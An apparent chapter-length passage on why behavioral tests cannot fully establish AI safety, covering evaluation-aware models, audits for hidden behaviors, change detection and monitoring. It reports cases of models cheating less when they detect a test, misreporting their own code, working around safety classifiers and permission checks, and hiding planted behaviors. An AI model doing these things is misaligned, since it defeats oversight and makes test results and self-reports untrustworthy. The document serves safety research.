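### A theorem about tests that a model can recognize

The formulas so far treat a model as a fixed rule that responds to each input in the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. But a test may differ from ordinary use in its wording, its format or the tools it provides, and a model can respond to those differences. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about what testers can then conclude. It concerns policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation, and it has three premises:

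- **Finite tests.** The testers observe the model in only a finite set of interactions.
- **A rich set of possible policies.** Among the policies the model could have, at least two agree on everything the testers observe and differ elsewhere.
- **Sensitivity to signs of testing.** The possible policies include some that depend on cues about whether a test is under way.

The theorem shows that no test based on those interactions alone can distinguish the two policies. In the proof, the probability of a recorded conversation is the product of the probabilities of the testers' questions and the model's answers. Both policies give each answer with the same probability in every tested situation, so every possible set of records, and any score computed from it, has the same probability under both.

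Much of this is close to true by definition. If two policies agree on everything the testers observe, the testers can't tell them apart by observation. The polynomial example shows the same thing without involving any cues.

One more test input is enough to settle the polynomial's behavior, but the premise about cues allows a policy that behaves well whenever it detects a test. More questions of the same recognizable kind won't reveal that policy's other behavior, even if every question is new. The theorem applies whether a model simply relies on some feature of the test format or changes its behavior in order to pass.

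Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross a grid without stepping on lava. The test layouts always include visible guardrails, but half of the deployment layouts have none. One agent avoids lava everywhere, and another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. The table gives their failure rates over 100,000 runs in each setting.

| Agent | Test layouts | Layouts in use |
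|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009 percent | 0.024 percent |
| Careful only near guardrails | 0.008 percent | 48.4 percent |

We could have predicted the size of this gap from the distribution-shift argument. Half of the uses involve layouts without guardrails, which never appear in the test, so a network could pass the test and still fail in about 50 percent of uses.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to behave differently when it receives a sign that it is being tested. This shows that current models can have such policies, but not that ordinary training produces them.

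Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as conditional, "not intended as a universal impossibility result", and accepts that testing is indispensable for measuring abilities and finding failures. The paper doesn't treat good behavior in a test as evidence of deception, and it considers benchmarks valid within the range of situations they cover. If we knew that a model could follow only a narrow set of policies, such as simple linear ones, a finite test might identify which one it follows.

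Other theoretical work finds related limits. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives conditions under which testers can't detect from a model's behavior that it is underperforming. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* uses cryptography to prove that testers with limited computing power can't always distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one.

### How much difference a cue allows

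Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how differently a model can behave in tests and in use. The model can respond to the setting only through what it observes, so its behavior can't depend on the setting more than those observations do. If tests and ordinary uses are equally likely beforehand, the limit is:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here I is the information that the model's observations carry about the setting, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any type of action, such as a harmful answer.

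Suppose the only cue lets a model guess the setting correctly 55 percent of the time. That cue carries about 0.005 nats, so V is at most 0.1, and a model that never gave a harmful answer in tests could still give one in up to 10 percent of uses. If the cue always identifies the setting, the formula gives a limit above 1, so it doesn't rule out any rate of harmful answers in use.

A disguise would have to be extremely good to preserve the precision of a large test. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.03 percentage points, the size of the bound from 10,000 clean trials, the best possible guess about whether the model is being tested could be right only 50.015 percent of the time. A model may not use the available cues, so its behavior may change far less than this limit allows, but the testers can't learn that from the test results alone.

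One response is to test whether a model has the abilities it would need to exploit such cues. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, tests whether models can work out facts about their setting and find ways around oversight. The paper argues that a model that fails these tests very likely couldn't succeed at scheming (secretly pursuing a goal its developer doesn't want) in deployment. This argument doesn't apply to models that can pass the tests.

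### Recent models and test recognition

The newest models recognize many tests. In November, Anthropic announced two versions of one underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a measurement of test recognition from that model's system card. An automated investigator studied the model's internal states during a behavioral audit, and a second model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made.

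Mythos 5.2 received such a score on 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5, all earlier models. These numbers depend on another model's interpretation of indirect evidence. cheema also objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of recognition's effect on behavior. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the other results for the effect.

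*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured such an effect in one setting, in a small experiment from the same month. The experiment gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57 percent | 53 percent |
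| Fable 5.2 | 34 percent | 7 percent |

If testers had included the line and users had not, the test would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating rate in this task by a factor of almost five. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line was the most revealing of several wordings from an earlier experiment, so a typical cue might have less effect. Fable 5.2 cheated on a separate programming task with a flawed scoring system, so its good behavior in the tempting environments did not extend to every test.

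### Misbehavior outside the tests

Anthropic's September system card describes misbehavior that monitoring caught while the company's staff were using Mythos 5.1. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

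Even if the rate were 0.01 percent and the test sampled at random from the same uses, 10,000 trials would have a 37 percent chance of missing the behavior. At a rate of 0.001 percent, that chance would be 90 percent. Yet a rate of 0.01 percent means 1,000 cases in ten million completions. The figure includes only what the monitoring caught, so the true rate may be higher.

The case shows that rare misbehavior can matter when people use a model at scale, but it isn't evidence that the freedom in the model's weights caused the misbehavior. The system card doesn't trace these actions to any property of the weights, and a model with no open directions could behave the same way.

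### How developers and official bodies describe the limits

Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior as "low" instead of "very low". The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It also found that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

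On one test, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without safeguards scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test measured influence on simulated people and its scores seemed close to their maximum. The use of simulated people is a case of the distribution-shift problem, because nobody knows how closely they resemble real ones.

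The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. As a result, dangerous capabilities could go undetected. It also reports that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

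Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, but most risk management remained voluntary. The European Union's AI Act makes some of it mandatory for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must assess and reduce the risks and evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke failures. Completing an evaluation doesn't prove that a model is safe. Under Anthropic's compliance framework for the EU's code of practice and a California law, outside evaluators contribute to the company's risk assessments and release decisions.

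### Claims a test can and cannot support

The table assumes a test of 10,000 trials in which the testers saw no failures, except in the last row, where they were looking for a dangerous ability.

| The test can support | The test cannot support |
|---|---|
| At 95 percent confidence, the model fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 uses, if the trials were a fair sample of those uses. | The model will not fail in ten million uses. |
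| If every kind of input is at most ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. | The model is safe on kinds of input that the test left out. |
| A model completed before the test has a low failure rate. | A model trained or chosen with the same questions has an equally low one. |
| The tested weights behaved well with the tested safeguards and instructions. | The model will behave as well after fine-tuning, compression or the removal of safeguards. |
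| The model behaved well under conditions it may have recognized as a test. | The model behaves as well when it sees no sign of a test. |
| The model has a dangerous ability, because it used that ability in the test. | The model lacks a dangerous ability, because it did not use that ability in the test. |

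## What evidence besides more test questions narrows the gap?

The results f(0) = 2 and f(1) = 4 don't determine the polynomial's value at x = 2, but testers can work it out without testing that input. The slope at x = 0 equals b, so measuring it gives b = 1, and the two test results then give c = 1 and f(2) = 8. Testers can also look up b in the list of weights instead of measuring the slope. With a neural network, they can likewise record more about each input, choose better inputs, compare several training runs or examine the weights. They can also check that the model people use is still the one they tested.

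### Recording probabilities

Token probabilities reveal differences in a model's weights that pass marks and output text do not. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used them in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) to check whether the model behind an online service had changed. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest token probabilities. These numbers vary slightly between requests even when the model stays the same, so they average ten responses from each of two dates. They then pool the 20 responses, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often the groups differ at least as much as the two dates did.

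To measure the method's sensitivity, they made 290 altered versions of five models (0.5 to 8 billion weights) by fine-tuning, adding noise or removing some weights. The AUC here is the probability that an altered model produces a larger difference than an unaltered one.

| What the tester compares | Tokens per test | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on 100 algebra questions | About 220,000 | 0.88 | $332 |
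| Texts written in reply to 25 prompts | About 49,000 | 0.67 | $146 |
| Probabilities after "x" | 48 | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The probabilities' overall lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but they were more sensitive to small changes. They reliably revealed the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions did so only when one in 16 was removed, and the texts only when half were. The probabilities could also reveal a single step of fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

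Twenty numbers can constrain at most 20 of a model's 8 billion weight directions. The method works because an ordinary update almost always has some component along those 20. It shows that the model has changed, but not what the model now does on other inputs. Someone who knew the prompt, "x", could design a weight change that kept the response the same, and a provider could recognize the monitoring requests and answer them consistently.

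### Prompts with tied answers

Most services return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gets nearly the same sensitivity from text by choosing prompts on which two tokens are tied for the highest score and using a low temperature. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature makes the top token almost certain unless another token has nearly the same score.

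Let q be the probability of the first token, T the temperature, and Δ the change in the gap between the two leading scores per unit step along some weight direction. If we ignore all other tokens, each sampled answer reveals a small step in that direction with a strength of:

q(1 − q)Δ²/T²

At T = 0.01, a tie gives q = 0.5 and a strength of 2,500Δ². If the first token leads by 0.1, the strength drops to about 0.45Δ², and if it leads by 1, the strength is practically zero. Tied answers, which lie exactly on the threshold, are the exception noted earlier, and each tied pair fixes one direction.

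Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and variation between runs make them fairly common. Among 20,000 short prompts per model, between 105 and 1,182 produced ties. In tests on nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights, using five tied prompts and three answers to each gave an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 for a year of hourly tests. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 for the same money.

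### Choosing inputs where the outputs are least determined

A well-chosen extra input can be much more informative than a random one. Suppose we know the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 exactly and can measure a third value to within 0.01. Measuring at x = 0.5 then determines f(2) to within 0.08, while measuring at x = 10 determines it to within about 0.0002. The local-ensemble score is far higher at x = 10, so it correctly ranks that input as more informative.

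Madras and colleagues used the score to choose training images, which raises the same problem as choosing test inputs. They began with 20 labeled pictures of digits or clothing, two from each class. In each round, they drew 500 unlabeled pictures at random, labeled the ten with the highest scores and trained again. These networks made fewer errors than networks trained on randomly chosen pictures, and the advantage grew in later rounds.

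The score can also miss inputs on which a network fails badly. In another experiment, networks learned to tell men from women using photographs in which every man wore eyeglasses and no woman did. The score flagged photographs that broke this pattern, with an AUC of 0.77. When the label was "attractive" instead of "male", the AUC was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, although the networks failed badly on such photographs. These networks were small, and the method's memory requirements limit its use on large language models.

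Stress tests address only the open directions that change one named behavior. HANS exposed the BERT classifiers' failure on passives, which ordinary sentence pairs had not revealed, because it was designed to test word order and grammar. Neither approach guarantees that testers will include a rare trigger phrase. The decisive sets described earlier would leave no direction open, but we don't know how to construct one for a language model.

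### Repeating the training

Retraining with different seeds addresses a separate uncertainty about which of the many networks that fit the data a training procedure will return. If testers run the same stress tests on 30 independently trained models and none has a given defect, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the procedure produces it in fewer than about one run in ten. Lowering that bound to one run in 100 takes about 300 runs, all without the defect.

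Researchers have compared seeds for image classifiers, BERT and the Pythia models, all much smaller than today's leading models. Training a leading model 30 times would cost about 30 times as much as training it once. A developer could save money by repeating only the fine-tuning, but this would miss differences that arise in pretraining, and those differences mattered for BERT. Madras and colleagues offer local ensembles as a partial substitute for retraining that takes less compute. The substitute is partial because separate runs can produce networks whose weights are too far apart for a search around one network to find the others. Repeated runs also can't reveal a defect they all share unless one of the stress tests measures it.

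### Looking inside the model

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute its output for any input, so in principle the weights determine all of its behavior. In practice there are too many inputs to run. Researchers use interpretability tools to try to learn how the model would behave on the remaining inputs from its weights and its activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it processes an input.

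Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (*Pando*, 2026) measured how much interpretability tools help to predict untested behavior. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a model with 2 billion weights to make yes/no decisions by hidden rules, such as "yes if oversight is low and risk is above 70". Each input had ten fields, and the rule used one to four of them. Another language model saw ten decisions, with or without a tool's output, and had to predict 90 more.

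The most useful tools were based on gradients, which show how strongly each field affects the decision, much as the slope at x = 0 revealed b. They raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points when the model explained its decisions falsely or not at all. Three other kinds of tool gave no reliable benefit, apparently because they mostly showed which fields and values were in the input, not which ones mattered. When the researchers had trained the model to explain its rule truthfully, asking the model for its rule worked at least as well as any tool.

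Zhong and colleagues also prove that a tool can raise the best possible accuracy in predicting an untested decision by at most √(I/2), where I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output gives about that decision beyond what the recorded answers and explanations give. With 0.02 nats, for example, the gain is at most 10 percentage points.

### Audits for hidden behavior

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior and ask others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that secretly pursued high scores from the system that rated its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered this objective. In another game, access to the models' outputs alone was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

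Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not admit it. The investigator could chat with the model and use one additional tool, then made ten guesses about the model's behavior. The table shows how often at least one guess was right.

| Additional tool | Uses internal states | Success rate, percent |
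|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5 |
| Letting the model continue varied raw texts | No | 58.0 |
| Letting the model write the user's messages | No | 53.2 |
| Starting the model's answers for it | No | 51.6 |
| Shifting activations toward honesty | Yes | 22.3 |

Internal tools helped mainly on models that were trained on documents describing the behavior and taught to conceal it with the weaker of two methods. On those models, the tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. When the stronger method was used, the tools made the investigator slightly less successful.

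For one model that was skeptical about AI regulation, chat alone revealed the skepticism in 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can label, raised this to 8, and a language model trained to describe activations in words raised it to 14. But two of the tools that used only the model's outputs reached 15. Sometimes the investigator didn't use the evidence a tool had found. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles.

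Other experiments fit this pattern. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models with 9 billion and 70 billion weights to use a fact while denying that they knew it. Activations revealed a user's gender even when the model denied knowing it, but writing the start of the model's answer for it worked better overall. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted medical biases. All three tools for examining the models' internals helped to find biases about race, but one of them made biases about age harder to find.

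A newer method changes the model instead of inspecting it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a few parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers can bring out hidden behaviors, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. This could help auditors find behaviors with rare triggers, which random test questions almost never contain. Its developers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

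Researchers planted all these behaviors through narrow fine-tuning, which may leave unusually clear traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviors that arise naturally. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives some evidence from ordinary development. In one case, a safety classifier stopped an early version of the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model then planned to have the user add the setting at launch. Features related to secrecy and evasion were active as it wrote this plan, though the plan's text mentioned neither. A second tool, which puts activations into words, suggested that the model treated the workaround as legitimate.

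The outputs alone would have shown the workaround, which the classifier blocked. The internal evidence added a clue about how the model represented what it was doing, which matters for predicting its behavior elsewhere. But the relationship between such clues and the model's actions isn't simple. In another case, strengthening a feature for unsafe code made the model refuse to keep searching for passwords and keys, and weakening the feature also reduced the searching.

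### Proofs from the weights

Suppose a safety rule forbids the polynomial from exceeding 200 for x between 0 and 10. Since b and c are positive, the output rises with x, so its highest value in this range is f(10) = 112. This short argument covers infinitely many inputs. A proof that covers every input a model could receive rules out violations on untested inputs, whether or not the model recognizes tests.

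*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) applied this idea to small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. Testing a model on every possible list would also prove its accuracy, but there are about 17 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and each additional number multiplies this by 64. The researchers instead turned an explanation of how the model works into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the aim as getting the tightest possible bound from a proof that takes as little computation as possible. Better explanations gave shorter proofs, and a poor explanation leads to a loose bound.

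These transformers had a single attention layer and no blocks of neurons. The main obstacle to extending the proofs to larger models is that parts of a network without a known structure need worst-case estimates, and the errors in these add up. In the polynomial, for example, when x is between −10 and 10, the term bx is at least −10 and cx² is at least 0, so the output is at least 2 − 10 + 0 = −8. The true minimum is higher, at 1.75, because the two terms reach their lowest values at different x. Gross and colleagues suggest that we may have to accept estimates of typical errors instead of proofs about the worst ones. Chatbots are harder still because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer.

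### Estimating rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, works on estimates of this looser kind. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ask how often a model's most likely next token is a particular token when inputs come from a known source. If the true rate is well below 1/n, a sample of n inputs will almost always contain no cases, so it can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

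One remedy is importance sampling. Software searches for inputs that make the token t more likely, samples from those, and weights each case it finds by the input's probability under the original source divided by its probability under the new one. Another remedy is to work with activations instead of text. The model picks t exactly when its last-layer activations give t a higher score than every other token, so one can estimate how often the activations fall in that region. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this approach for rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, ordinary sampling would need 3 billion inputs for a 95 percent chance of finding one case.

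*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) handles longer texts by dividing the work into stages. Suppose a text must pass four points in succession to produce a failure, and one in ten of the texts that reach each point passes it. The failure rate is then one in 10,000. If the software starts with 100 partial texts, about ten will pass the first point. The software makes ten copies of each, gives every copy a tenth of the original's weight and continues. After four stages and about 400 partial texts, it has a usable estimate, while 10,000 ordinary samples would contain only one failure on average. The method uses the model's internal states to judge which partial texts are most likely to lead to the failure. It made estimates more efficient and more reliable in safety-related tasks with small and large models.

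These methods lower the failure rates that testers can measure, but they depend on the source of inputs as much as ordinary sampling does.

### Keeping the tested model and the used model the same

The simplest way to check a copy of the weights for changes is to compare its cryptographic hash with the original's. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if even one weight does. Compression makes this harder, because a developer may sign the original weights while users run a compressed version. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a verifier who can repeat the compression exactly can still compare hashes. Otherwise, the verifier has to allow for harmless differences between computers, and about 2 million small edits, just under 0.2 percent of the weights, can go undetected. A targeted attack with even smaller edits changed the model's next token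 to one the attacker chose and passed all three statistical checks.

Users of an online service can't compute a hash, so they depend on tests like the two at the start of this section. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues followed 189 versions of models on ten providers' services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them. In the later study, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found eight lasting changes among 53 services in 23 days. One of these occurred because, according to the provider's public log, it had redirected requests for a model with 7 billion weights to an entirely different one with 14 billion.

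A model's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. In 2025, changes to the chatbot Grok's instructions caused three incidents. The same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

Developers need to test a model again after deliberately fine-tuning it. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) points out that test suites detect damage only in what existing benchmarks measure. It proposes also fitting the same two-parameter curve to the old and new models' outputs on a shared set of prompts and flagging any unusual shift for closer study. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) checks a model's activations for signs of altered safety training. Compressing one model with 8 billion weights changed the method's scores by at most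 4.4 percent, so compression alone should rarely set off a false alarm. But the researchers chose the thresholds using the same 14 models they evaluated the method on, so its accuracy on other models is unknown.

### Monitoring in use

Monitoring tests the model on the inputs it receives in deployment, so nobody has to guess how well the test questions represent real ones. If reviewers pick conversations at random after the conversations have ended, the model can't behave differently in the ones they check.

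Suppose a model fails once in a million uses and people use it ten million times a day. A test of 10,000 questions before release has only a 1 percent chance of finding a failure. A monitor that checks every conversation and detects half of the failures would find about five a day. About ten failures would already have happened, so monitoring can limit repeated harm but can't prevent the first case. If reviewers read only 100,000 conversations a day, with the same detection rate, and find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 6 in 100,000, or 600 failures in that day's ten million uses.

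The bound covers only the monitored period, and it depends on what the monitor examines. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a set of tasks that tempt models to cheat, an automated grader flagged some solutions in which the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, and the difference affected what the solutions did. These solutions looked honest at first, and peralice suspected a fault in the grader. A monitor that read only the model's descriptions of its work would have missed the misreporting.
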